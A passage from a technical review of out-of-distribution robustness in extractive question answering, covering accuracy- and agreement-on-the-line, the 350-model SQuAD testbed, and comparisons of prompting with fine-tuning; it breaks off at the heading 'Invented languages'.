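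In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks, each with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, longer training raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. When they plotted all ten networks together but kept only the models with ten passes, the trade-off was no longer visible and the points formed a vertical band, like the one an earlier study had reported. A plot of many models can therefore hide a negative correlation if it mixes networks that differ for other reasons. Teney and colleagues also found negative correlations to some extent on four of five further datasets.

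A negative correlation can arise when a feature predicts the right answer in one dataset but points to the wrong answer in the other. The more a model relies on that feature, the higher its ID accuracy and the lower its OOD accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, deliberately produced this effect with satellite images. They linked the region shown to the correct label in the training data, gave many images wrong labels, and trained more than 400 models. Among models that had memorised every training label, including the wrong ones, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when training stopped before the models had memorised the wrong labels.

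Their explanation is that a model can memorise wrong labels only by using features that have nothing to do with the task. Each such feature has little effect on in-distribution accuracy, but the effects add up when all these features change in the new data. In their linear experiments, more training data made this worse because it contained more wrong labels to memorise. SQuAD also has inconsistent labels, mostly about where an answer should end, but fine-tuning usually makes only a few passes through the data and probably stops well before the model memorises them.

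Averages can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard OOD test sets for groups of examples on which higher ID accuracy doesn't predict higher OOD accuracy. According to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models and looked for examples that the models with the highest ID accuracy got wrong, separating out those that were simply hard to classify. In some test sets, they found that higher ID accuracy predicted lower OOD accuracy on more than half of the examples. A search like this will find a few such examples in almost any test set, so the groups' size and recognisable themes are better evidence than their existence.

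*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that benchmarks show a positive line because they contain no change that makes a shortcut harmful. That may well be true of SquadShifts. Crowdworkers wrote its questions while looking at the passage, as they did for SQuAD, so word overlap between the question and the sentence containing the answer probably still helps on Amazon reviews. Models that rely heavily on shortcuts could therefore produce the lines seen on SquadShifts, as long as the shortcuts keep working.

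Some evidence suggests that, for text, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy depends on the task. Teney and colleagues revisited earlier experiments and found a negative correlation on three test sets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Those test sets involve severe shifts, and the task is known for shortcuts. Question-answering experiments by the same researchers, with milder shifts, showed a positive correlation. Question answering also has exceptions, including SearchQA and DROP.

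### Agreement-on-the-line

Fitting a line normally requires labelled examples from the new dataset, and a developer often has only unlabelled text. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate the line without labels. They measured agreement, the share of examples on which two models h and h′ give the same prediction:

$$\text{Agr}(h, h') = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathbb{1}\{h(x) = h'(x)\}\right]$$

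Whether the shared prediction is correct makes no difference, so agreement needs no labels. When neural networks' ID and OOD accuracies lay on a line, the ID and OOD agreement of pairs of networks did too, with nearly the same slope a and intercept b:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{OOD}}(h)) = a \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{ID}}(h)) + b$$

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{OOD}}(h,h')) = a \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{ID}}(h,h')) + b$$

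Baek and colleagues' method, ALine-S, therefore fits a and b to the agreement between many pairs of models, then uses them to estimate a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy.

In an invented example with two pairs of models, one pair agrees on 84.1 per cent of the ID examples and 69.1 per cent of the OOD examples. The probits of these rates are 1.0 and 0.5. The other pair agrees on 97.7 and 90.3 per cent, with probits of 2.0 and 1.3. The line through these two points has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.3. A model with 93.3 per cent ID accuracy has an ID probit of 1.5, so its estimated OOD probit is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.3 = 0.9, which corresponds to an accuracy of 81.6 per cent.

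A second version, ALine-D, also uses how often each particular model agrees with the others on the new data. For any pair, the two equations combine to give

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{OOD}}(h)) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{OOD}}(h'))}{2} = \Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{OOD}}(h,h')) + a\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{ID}}(h)) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{ID}}(h'))}{2} - \Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{ID}}(h,h'))\right)$$

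Every term on the right-hand side is known without OOD labels. Three or more models give enough pairs to solve for each model's OOD accuracy.

For question answering, Baek and colleagues replaced exact agreement with the F1 between two models' answers. Across 99 models from the SquadShifts study, the agreement line for Amazon reviews had an R² of 0.94. ALine-D's estimates were off by an average of 2.8 F1 points, which is accurate enough to be useful given that the average drop on Amazon is 17.4 points.

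Developers can partly check the method's reliability without labels. On Camelyon17, ID accuracy explained only 26 per cent of the variance in OOD accuracy, and ID agreement explained 23 per cent of the variance in OOD agreement, so a developer could have seen from agreement alone that the line was unreliable. But the match between the two lines is an empirical finding without a proof, and it mostly fails for classifiers other than neural networks. Models that rely on the same shortcut will also agree on wrong answers. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting OOD performance, found that current methods fail on datasets whose subgroups carry strong misleading correlations.

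### Fine-tuned language models

Agreement is informative only if models make somewhat different mistakes. Most of Baek and colleagues' image networks were trained from scratch for a long time, but fine-tuning changes a pretrained model only slightly, so fine-tuned copies of the same language model might agree too often on new data. Saxena and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, using 450 full fine-tuning runs of two small open language models, GPT-2 Medium and OPT-125M.

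They varied one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights of the added output layer, the order of the training examples, or which 10 per cent of the training data each run received. When only the output layer's starting weights varied, the agreement line matched the accuracy line. When the order or subset varied, agreement on the new data stayed too high, so the agreement line lay closer to the diagonal where ID and OOD scores are equal. The table gives ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true F1 and includes a smaller experiment with BERT.

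| What differed between runs | GPT-2 Medium: Amazon / Reddit | OPT-125M: Amazon / Reddit | BERT: Amazon / Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer's starting weights | 6.3 / 3.5 | 6.5 / 5.4 | 14.7 / 8.6 |
| Order of the examples | 10.3 / 9.6 | 11.4 / 8.7 | 16.6 / 9.2 |
| Subset of the examples | 16.2 / 13.9 | 11.2 / 9.7 | 22.1 / 18.6 |

A 6 per cent error on a true F1 of 70 is about 4 points. Random output layers gave the best estimates for all three models, but for BERT they did only slightly better than reordering the data.

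Saxena and colleagues then fine-tuned eleven base models, from GPT-2 and OPT up to Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and found that all lay on the same accuracy line. This surprised them, because image models with different pretraining data often lie on different lines. They suspect that the language models' pretraining texts were too similar to make a difference. The models date from 2019 to 2023, so the result may not hold for newer ones with more varied pretraining data.

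With this mixed group and random output layers, ALine-D's average error was 1.6 per cent on the New York Times, 3.6 per cent on both Reddit and Amazon, and 6.3 per cent on the new Wikipedia set, even though the text had changed least there. A method based on the models' confidence had errors of 19 per cent on Reddit and 24 per cent on Amazon, though it did slightly better on Wikipedia. The comparison is a little unfair because the confidence method had to estimate exact match instead of F1.

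### Which models share a line

The shared line also includes models adapted by methods other than full fine-tuning. Saxena and colleagues adapted the Llama models with LoRA. In their separate test on Reddit, GPT-2 models adapted with LoRA or one of two other parameter-efficient methods followed the same trend as fully fine-tuned ones. Models fine-tuned to write their answers as text also formed a line, but that experiment did not test whether it was the same as the line for span prediction.

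For zero-shot models, however, Saxena and colleagues found only a weak correlation between ID and OOD F1 when they tested OLMo-7B checkpoints from different points in pretraining. Miller and colleagues had seen a similar difference in image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet. Those fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 stayed on the usual line, but those applied to CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning followed another line, closer to equal scores on the two test sets. Their conjecture that OOD accuracy is predictable to within about one percentage point for certain shifts therefore covers only models with ordinary training on the ID dataset.

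A model can also rise above the trend line without becoming more robust. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a good classifier's predictions with random guesses puts it above a line fitted on the probit scale. Something similar can happen with F1. Suppose the fully fine-tuned model that scored 90 on SQuAD and 70 on the new data gave unusable output on a random half of the questions. Its scores would fall to 45 and 35. The invented baseline trend used earlier (a = 0.8, b = −0.9) predicts only 26 on the new data for a model that scores 45 on SQuAD, so the model's effective robustness would be +9 even though it does worse on both datasets. A prompted model that often ignores the expected answer format could gain effective robustness in the same way.

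A developer who has fine-tuned several models on SQuAD can therefore use the line to predict another fine-tuned model's accuracy on Amazon reviews, usually to within a few points, and can reasonably choose the model with the highest SQuAD score. The line is a poor guide to choosing between a fine-tuned model and a prompted one, because the prompted model's accuracy may be well above or below it. That choice requires testing both models on labelled examples of the new data.

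## A testbed of over 350 models and 16 datasets

In 2022, Awadalla and colleagues compared fine-tuned and prompted models on the same data. They tested over 350 models, ranging from 11 million to 175 billion parameters (weights). SQuAD was the in-distribution (ID) dataset, and 15 other datasets were out-of-distribution (OOD). Most models followed the same trend between ID and OOD accuracy, whatever their design. The main exceptions were models that had learned little or nothing from SQuAD.

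### The datasets

Four of the 15 OOD datasets are the SquadShifts sets. The other eleven come from a competition whose organisers converted 18 question-answering datasets to SQuAD's format (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019, *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*). Passage lengths below are averages in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Dataset | Text | Source of the questions | Writer saw the passage? | Passage length | Test questions |
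|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (ID) | Wikipedia | Crowdworkers | Yes | 137 | 10,570 |
| SquadShifts (four sets) | Wikipedia, New York Times, Reddit, Amazon | Crowdworkers | Yes | Similar to SQuAD | 7,938 to 10,065 each |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | Crowdworkers, combining two paragraphs | Yes | 232 | 5,904 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | Crowdworkers, on quantities | Yes | 243 | 1,503 |
| RACE | English exams in China | Exam writers | Yes | 349 | 674 |
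| TextbookQA | School science textbooks | Experts | Yes | 657 | 1,503 |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | Google searches | No | 153 | 12,836 |
| RelationExtraction | Wikipedia | Templates filled from a database | No | 30 | 2,948 |
| BioASQ | Medical abstracts | Experts | No | 248 | 1,504 |
| NewsQA | CNN articles | Crowdworkers, from headline and summary | No | 599 | 4,212 |
| DuoRC | Film plots | Crowdworkers, from another summary | No | 681 | 1,501 |
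| SearchQA | Google search snippets | The quiz show *Jeopardy!* | No | 749 | 16,980 |
| TriviaQA | Web pages | Trivia websites | No | 784 | 7,785 |

In seven of the datasets, people or programs wrote the questions without seeing the passage, a case that SquadShifts does not cover.

Converting the datasets to SQuAD's format changed some of them. Fisch and colleagues cut passages to 800 tokens and kept only questions whose answer appears word for word in the passage. The answer requirement removed the DROP questions whose answer is a number the reader has to calculate. RACE and TextbookQA were multiple-choice tests, and without the options a question may have more than one good answer. SearchQA and TriviaQA pair each question with search results that contain the answer but don't always support it.

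The OOD score is the average F1 over the 15 datasets, so RACE's 674 questions count as much as SearchQA's 16,980. SquadShifts, the data most similar to SQuAD, makes up more than a quarter of the average.

### Models and settings

The models come from eleven families of pretrained model, adapted in different ways. BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, SpanBERT and Splinter are encoder-only models, which process the whole input at once and do not normally produce text. GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and OPT are decoder-only models, which produce text one token at a time. T5 and BART combine an encoder with a decoder.

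| Method | SQuAD examples | Runs per setting | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, span prediction | All | Usually one | Two passes through the data |
| Full fine-tuning, prompt | All | Usually one | Two passes for T5 and BART, five for decoder-only models |
| Few-shot fine-tuning, either kind | 16 to 1,024, doubling each time | Three, with different examples | Ten or more passes for most models |
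| In-context learning | One or four | Three, but one for OPT-175B | Example passages cut to 100 tokens, test passages to 200 |
| Zero-shot inference | None | One | Same prompt without solved examples |

With the last two methods, the model could write at most 20 tokens per answer. The testbed also includes parameter-efficient methods, such as LoRA, and two training methods meant to add robustness, but neither group differed noticeably from ordinary fine-tuning.

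### Architecture and size

Almost every model scored lower on the new datasets than on SQuAD. The drop was largest for the models with the best SQuAD scores, all of which were fully fine-tuned.

Among models fine-tuned with a span-prediction layer, encoder-only, decoder-only and encoder-decoder models all followed the same trend between accuracy on the original dataset and accuracy on new ones. A better architecture raised both accuracies, but did not raise accuracy on new datasets beyond what the trend predicted. The model families also differ in their pretraining text, and Awadalla and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of architecture. The two effects could in principle have cancelled out, but it would be odd for that to happen in so many families at once.

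To examine model size, the study compared fine-tuned versions of BERT with one another, and did the same for GPT-2. Models within each family share the same architecture and pretraining text. Effective robustness was not strongly related to the number of parameters. Larger models can still have higher OOD scores, but only by about as much as their higher SQuAD scores predict.

This result covers a narrow range of sizes. The largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as OPT-175B, and all the models in the comparison were fine-tuned. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether size matters for prompted models.

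### Zero-shot and in-context models

Zero-shot and in-context models lay well above the baseline trend. The in-context models formed a fairly tight trend of their own, so a developer choosing among them could still use SQuAD scores as a guide to accuracy on new datasets.

Although the in-context models had greater effective robustness, the best of them only matched the best fine-tuned model's OOD score and was over 10 points worse on SQuAD. A developer in 2022 who expected both SQuAD-like and unfamiliar questions would have done better with the fine-tuned model. For unfamiliar questions alone, the choice could have depended on cost or a lack of training data.

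Awadalla and colleagues recommend work on improving the ID accuracy of in-context learning, since a gain there might also raise accuracy on other datasets, along the higher in-context trend. That depends on how the gain is achieved. A better pretrained model may well stay on that trend, but their few-shot experiments suggest that a model trained further on SQuAD would not.

The baseline seems to extend reasonably well to low SQuAD scores, at least for the average over all 15 datasets. This matters because the line is fit to fully fine-tuned models, which mostly have high SQuAD scores, while many prompted models score much lower. If the true relation curves at the lower end, a prompted model could appear robust only because the line predicts too low a score. The few-shot span-prediction models are a partial check, because they have fewer training examples and should cover lower scores. They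 followed a trend similar to that of the fully fine-tuned models.

### Fine-tuning on 16 to 1,024 examples

The few-shot span-prediction models stayed near the baseline, which also agrees with the image-classification results. Prompt fine-tuned models, which wrote their answers as text, were more robust than models with a new span-prediction layer trained on the same numbers of SQuAD examples. They were also more robust than any other models whose weights Awadalla and colleagues had changed.

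Both few-shot methods change the model's weights, but they did not do equally badly, so changing the weights is probably not enough to remove a zero-shot model's robustness. Awadalla and colleagues suggest that a model keeps some of this robustness when it continues to generate text. A span-prediction layer starts from random weights and has to learn what an answer is from SQuAD alone, so it would plausibly depend more on SQuAD's peculiarities.

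Encoder-only models such as BERT can be used only in the span-prediction group, so the two groups differ in their pretrained models as well as in how they produce answers. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the added layer.

Awadalla and colleagues describe prompt fine-tuning in general as more robust than span prediction, but they list only its few-shot version as an exception to the common trend. The advantage is probably smaller when prompt fine-tuning uses the full training set.

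The number of examples had a clearer effect. As it rose from 16 to 1,024, few-shot GPT models improved on SQuAD but lost effective robustness, which fits with zero-shot GPT models being more robust than fully fine-tuned ones. Awadalla and colleagues favour the explanation that fine-tuning makes a model too specialised in its training task.

Training on more examples can raise a model's accuracy on new data even as its effective robustness falls. Suppose a model trained on 16 examples scores 50 on SQuAD and 42 on the new data. The invented baseline trend from earlier (a = 0.8, b = −0.9) predicts 29 on the new data, so the model's effective robustness is +13. With 1,024 examples, it scores 80 and 60. The trend now predicts 55, so effective robustness has fallen to +5. The larger training set is still the better choice, because the model answers far more of the new questions correctly.

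Among the prompt fine-tuned models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B were more robust than the rest, which could mean that models with better zero-shot ability keep more of it through light fine-tuning. But they were also the only few-shot models with more than a billion parameters. Awadalla and colleagues could not tell whether size or architecture was responsible, and suggest running the same test on larger versions of T5.

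### Three datasets that depart from the average

On most of the 15 datasets, the trends looked much like the average trend. The exceptions were SearchQA, DROP and the new Wikipedia set from SquadShifts.

All models lay close to the diagonal on the new Wikipedia set, in line with the small drops seen earlier. Adaptation methods could therefore differ almost not at all in how much accuracy they lost on this set, so including it in the average probably makes the differences between methods look slightly smaller than they are on the other datasets.

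#### SearchQA

Trends were flatter on SearchQA, where a gain on SQuAD brought only a small gain. Zero-shot and in-context models also lost their advantage there, except for the two largest models Awadalla and colleagues single out, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and OPT-175B. Few-shot prompt fine-tuning still did better than the other kinds of fine-tuning.

Truncated passages may explain why in-context models lost their advantage on SearchQA. These models received only 200 tokens of passages that average 749, so the answer may often have been in the part that was cut. But TriviaQA's passages are even longer, and Awadalla and colleagues do not report the same loss of advantage there. They also mention the 200-token limit only for in-context learning, yet zero-shot models lost their advantage on SearchQA too.

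Unfamiliar form may be a better explanation. *Jeopardy!* clues are statements instead of questions, and the passage is a string of search snippets, which a small model may find hard to understand without training. Larger models may cope better, or they may already know the answers, since *Jeopardy!* asks about well-known facts and a model with billions of parameters can store many of them from pretraining. If they do know the answers, some of what looks like robust reading on SearchQA is recall. Testing the models without the passages would help distinguish recall from reading.

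#### DROP

On DROP, few-shot and fully fine-tuned models together follow a trend with two straight segments. Performance improves slowly until a model reaches about 70 F1 on SQuAD, and rapidly after that. Awadalla and colleagues compare this to abilities that appear abruptly as language models grow.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues found a similar bend in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (2023), where they varied the size, training time, training data and number of trainable weights of models fine-tuned on SQuAD. They suggest that a model first learns shortcuts, which help on SQuAD but hardly anywhere else, and only later learns the task itself. This explanation seems to fit DROP well, because matching words between question and passage is a poor way to pick the right number from several.

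Some of the bend that Yuan and colleagues found may come from their use of raw F1 scores, because a straight line on the logit scale looks curved on a raw one. On the invented baseline trend, going from 50 to 70 on SQuAD adds 16 points to the predicted OOD score, and going from 70 to 90 adds 26. Raw scores cannot explain the bend on DROP, which Awadalla and colleagues plotted on logit axes. But that bend may partly mark the boundary between the few-shot and fully fine-tuned models, which differ in more than their SQuAD scores.

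The bend also makes effective robustness on DROP alone harder to interpret than the average. If one straight line covers both segments, a model's distance from that line depends partly on where the model lies along the bend.

### Weak points in the design

#### A single training dataset

Every adapted model learned from SQuAD, including the in-context models, whose prompts contained one or four examples from its training set. Awadalla and colleagues acknowledge that SQuAD's Wikipedia articles may not be the best basis for a model meant to work on many kinds of text. A model fine-tuned on NewsQA or Natural Questions would have learned different patterns, and the gap between fine-tuned and prompted models might be larger or smaller. The testbed therefore supports a conclusion about fine-tuning on SQuAD, but not about fine-tuning in general, which would require repeating the experiment with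 other training sets.

#### Size and adaptation method

Nearly all the few-shot fine-tuned models had fewer than a billion parameters, while the in-context group included GPT-J and OPT-175B. Larger models are usually also pretrained on more text. A prompted model may therefore be above the line because of its size, its pretraining or the lack of fine-tuning on SQuAD.

Size doesn't affect robustness among fine-tuned models, which suggests that it isn't the whole explanation. But larger models could start with an advantage that fine-tuning removes, and comparing fine-tuned models would miss it. Size does seem to matter for prompted models on SearchQA. GPT models become less robust as the number of fine-tuning examples rises from 16 to 1,024. This is better evidence for the effect of fine-tuning, because the pretrained model stays the same while the amount of training changes.

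#### Truncated passages

SQuAD's passages average 137 tokens, so cutting them off at 200 tokens leaves most of them largely intact. Five of the OOD datasets average about 600 tokens or more, and in-context models received at most about a third of a passage of that length. This probably lowered their OOD scores more than their SQuAD scores, which would make in-context learning look less robust than it is. That makes the advantage Awadalla and colleagues found for in-context learning more notable.

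Cutting the solved examples to 100 tokens may have lowered the scores on every dataset. In some examples, the cut must have removed the answer from the passage, so the prompt included an answer that the passage didn't contain. This is a poor demonstration of extractive question answering.

#### Wordy answers

The F1 penalty for long answers affects models that write their answers as text. One SQuAD question asks how many student newspapers the University of Notre Dame has, and the reference answer is "three". A model that writes "three" followed by 14 more words gets an F1 of only 0.125. Decoder-only models without further training tend to run on like this, although the 20-token limit on answers limits how much F1 they lose.

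Later work shows how large the effect can be. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models on questions from four datasets, including DROP and HotpotQA, and compared their F1 scores with the verdicts of other language models used as judges. On DROP, Llama 3.1 70B had an F1 of 51, but the three judges marked 83 to 87 per cent of its answers correct.

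To check the judges, two of the researchers marked 1,288 answers by hand. The best judge's verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.85, compared with 0.40 for F1 and 0.22 for exact match. F1 is a graded score, so Ho and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its F1 was at least 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raised the correlation only to 0.45. Their models, unlike those in the 2022 testbed, reasoned step by step before answering, so the size of the gap may be different in the testbed.

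Fischer and colleagues found that on the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo scored 70.0 F1 but only 43.8 exact match, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 81.4 F1 and 76.5 exact match. Many of GPT-4 Turbo's answers therefore shared words with the reference without matching it. The Llama models added polite phrases and stray formatting marks, and removing these with a few simple rules greatly improved their scores. A comparison between prompted and fine-tuned models can thus depend on how carefully someone cleans the output.

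Wordy answers could bias Awadalla and colleagues' main result in either direction. If wordiness lowers a model's score by the same proportion on every dataset, its effective robustness rises, for the same reason that a model with unusable output on half the questions moves above the line. If the model's answers are wordier on new datasets than on SQuAD, its effective robustness falls. In-context examples should reduce the problem by showing how short an answer should be, so the positions of the in-context models are a little more trustworthy than those of the zero-shot models.

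#### Few repeated runs

The results include only one run of most fully fine-tuned models, although the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a new layer can change a model's score considerably. Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa Large six times to check for this variation and found negligible differences in average effective robustness. This makes relying on single runs less of a concern for the baseline, which depends on many models anyway.

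Single points call for more caution. A prompted model's accuracy can depend a good deal on which one or four examples it is given, and OPT-175B had only one run with each number. The argument relies on OPT-175B more than a single run would normally justify, because it is one of the two models that kept the advantage on SearchQA.

### Newer models

The models in the testbed date from 2022 or earlier. The decoder-only ones lacked the instruction-following training that later models use to answer in a requested format. Several studies have since repeated parts of the work with newer models.

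The result on architecture has held up so far. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena and colleagues found that Alpaca and Vicuna, which had been trained to follow instructions before they were fine-tuned on SQuAD, fell on the same accuracy line on SquadShifts as the other models. The zero-shot results are less consistent, as the scatter among the OLMo-7B checkpoints showed. Zero-shot models may therefore lie above the line as a group without any particular one being a safe choice.

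*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* comes closest to repeating the main comparison. Yuan and colleagues used SQuAD as the in-distribution dataset and compared fine-tuned versions of T5 with Meta's LLaMA and two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The in-context examples came from SQuAD, and the scores below are F1.

| Model and method | SQuAD | NewsQA | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
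| T5, fine-tuned | 93.1 | 63.8 | 37.5 |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned | 94.4 | 66.4 | 34.8 |
| LLaMA-7B, zero-shot | 59.0 | 40.8 | 45.8 |
| text-davinci-003, zero-shot | 83.7 | 54.8 | 63.7 |
| text-davinci-003, in-context | 82.3 | 54.8 | 69.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, zero-shot | 81.2 | 47.7 | 64.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, in-context | 82.8 | 50.4 | 64.1 |

On SearchQA, the prompted models had the highest scores as well as the smaller drops. Even LLaMA-7B, which scored 34 points below the smaller T5 on SQuAD, scored 8 points above it on SearchQA. This fits the earlier finding that larger prompted models keep their advantage on this dataset. The two T5 models illustrate the flat trend, since the larger one scored higher on SQuAD but slightly lower on SearchQA.

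The result was the opposite on NewsQA, where both fine-tuned models beat every prompted one. Zero-shot GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 34 points lower on NewsQA than on SQuAD, a larger drop than the smaller T5's 29 points. Some of this was probably due to format, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 50.4 to 56.6 when the in-context examples came from NewsQA instead of SQuAD. Yuan and colleagues think that examples from the same dataset give a model more precise instructions about its passages and style of question.

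The way they chose the datasets favours the prompted models. They preferred candidates on which a T5 fine-tuned on SQuAD lost the most accuracy, and selected none for being hard for GPT-3.5. A large win for prompted models on SearchQA is therefore less surprising, while a loss on NewsQA is more informative because it came despite this advantage. They also warn that the OpenAI models may have seen the test datasets in pretraining.

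Evidence from other tasks supports the 2022 testbed's findings, though less clearly for question answering. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) compared fine-tuned models with GPT-4, which received four solved examples, and found that the fine-tuned models generally lost more performance on new domains. But question answering was one of two tasks in which fine-tuned models did not consistently score higher on the domain they were trained on than on others, so there was little drop for prompting to reduce.

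Yuan and colleagues also tried light fine-tuning, on a smaller scale than Awadalla and colleagues. Before it was fine-tuned on SQuAD examples for this test, T5-3B scored 46.6 on SQuAD, 21.4 on NewsQA and 13.4 on SearchQA. Fine-tuning on five of them raised these scores to 57.7, 26.0 and 15.1. The gain on SQuAD was more than twice the gain on NewsQA and over six times the gain on SearchQA.

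## Controlled comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning

Zero-shot and in-context models in Awadalla and colleagues' testbed did better on new datasets than expected from their SQuAD scores, but many of them were also larger than the fine-tuned models and had seen more text in pretraining. This confound is greater in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022). *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* took examples from six question-answering datasets and tested models on six others. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the first six, scored 62.1 F1 on the new ones, 19.5 points lower than on the first six. GPT-3, with eight solved examples in its prompt, scored 77.2, a drop of 2.6 points.

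This RoBERTa model has 123 million parameters, and GPT-3 has roughly a thousand times as many. The difference could therefore come from prompting, size or pretraining. Other studies have held one or more of these fixed, though mostly on tasks other than question answering.

### Models with equal in-distribution scores

Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) asked in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* whether models that need fewer training examples also do better on new data. They call one model more sample-efficient than another if it needs fewer in-distribution (ID) examples to reach the same ID score, and more robust if it has a higher out-of-distribution (OOD) score at the same ID score. This definition of robustness matches effective robustness, except that it compares a model with another model instead of the baseline trend.

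Training two models to exactly the same score is hard, so Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each one on training sets of different sizes and interpolated between the results. In a hypothetical example, model A scores 76 on SQuAD and 58 on new data after training on 500 examples, and 84 on SQuAD and 66 on new data after training on 4,000. Interpolation estimates that model A would score 62 on the new data when it scores 80 on SQuAD. Model B reaches 80 on SQuAD after only 300 examples and also scores 62 on the new data, so it is more sample-efficient than A but no more robust.

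Liu and colleagues studied 14 datasets across three tasks: extractive question answering, natural language inference, and sentiment analysis (deciding whether a review is positive or negative). For question answering, they tested BERT in five sizes, from 2 layers to 24, and RoBERTa models pretrained on 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens. Larger models and more pretraining text both improved sample efficiency, but neither changed average robustness much. BioASQ, a set of medical questions, was an exception. Among models with equal SQuAD scores, those with more pretraining text did better on it, perhaps because a larger sample of web text contains more medical vocabulary.

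This is weak evidence against size or pretraining fully explaining the testbed's results. The largest BERT has only 340 million parameters, and a billion tokens is very little pretraining text compared with what prompted models are trained on. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned all the question-answering models, so the experiment doesn't test how size affects a prompted model.

Their prompting results cover only inference and sentiment tasks, because prompt fine-tuning does not suit extractive question answering with models like BERT, which fill in missing words. On these tasks, prompt fine-tuning improved average robustness when training examples were scarce. The advantage disappeared by about 1,000 examples for inference and about 130 for sentiment. If question answering is similar, prompt fine-tuning on all of SQuAD would keep little of the advantage that Awadalla and colleagues found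 with small training sets.

Zero-shot inference did not add to that advantage. The zero-shot models lay on or below the trend for prompt fine-tuning, although they had trained on no in-distribution examples.

Results for individual pairs of datasets often differed from the average. When Liu and colleagues trained BERT models to predict sentiment in single sentences and tested them on whole paragraphs, larger models were less robust than smaller ones, because they did better on the sentences but no better on the paragraphs. Something similar could happen in question answering, where passages also vary greatly in length.

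### The same model with the same number of examples

*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same pretrained models, seven sizes of OPT from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Each model was given 16 examples, either in the prompt or as training data. Fine-tuning ran for 40 passes through the examples. It was a form of prompt fine-tuning, because the models answered "Yes" or "No" without a new output layer.

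The main task was natural language inference, with examples from two datasets, MNLI and RTE. The out-of-distribution test set, HANS, measures whether a model relies on word overlap. When two sentences in MNLI share most of their words, the second usually follows from the first. In HANS it follows only half of the time, so a model that relies on overlap scores 50 per cent.

The table gives the fine-tuned model's accuracy on HANS minus that of the in-context model of the same size, in percentage points, averaged over ten sets of examples.

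| OPT model | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | +2 | +1 |
| 2.7 billion | +3 | +1 |
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Small models did poorly on HANS with either method, so the small differences at the top of the table are not very informative. Fine-tuning was clearly better at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. A second model family, Pythia, gave similar results on RTE, with fine-tuning ahead by 8 points at 6.9 billion parameters and 6 points at 12 billion.

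In-context learning and fine-tuning performed equally well at 30 billion parameters. From 13 to 30 billion, in-context learning improved by 4 to 7 points and fine-tuning lost 4 or 5. The largest model in the question-answering testbed, OPT-175B, is almost six times as large, and it is hard to tell from these results which method would do better at that size.

Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is ahead at 30 billion parameters, but this seems to depend on how one chooses the checkpoint (the saved stage of training). The table uses the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy, while their main comparison uses the one with the best accuracy on HANS itself. They found that 50 labelled OOD examples were enough to pick a good checkpoint, but that is three times the size of the training set, and a developer who had those examples could also train on them.

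Neither in-context learning nor fine-tuning was very accurate. With OPT-30B, in-context learning averaged 71.4 per cent on MNLI and 61.7 per cent on RTE, both of which had only two possible answers. In recognising paraphrases, only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving the more common answer.

The larger fine-tuned models improved on HANS as the number of training examples rose to 128. In the testbed, more SQuAD examples lowered the GPT models' effective robustness. These results are compatible because HANS accuracy is a plain out-of-distribution score, while effective robustness accounts for in-distribution accuracy.

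It is less clear how far the results on HANS apply to question answering. HANS penalises reliance on word overlap, which probably still helps on Amazon reviews or newspaper articles, so a method could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

### Invented languages

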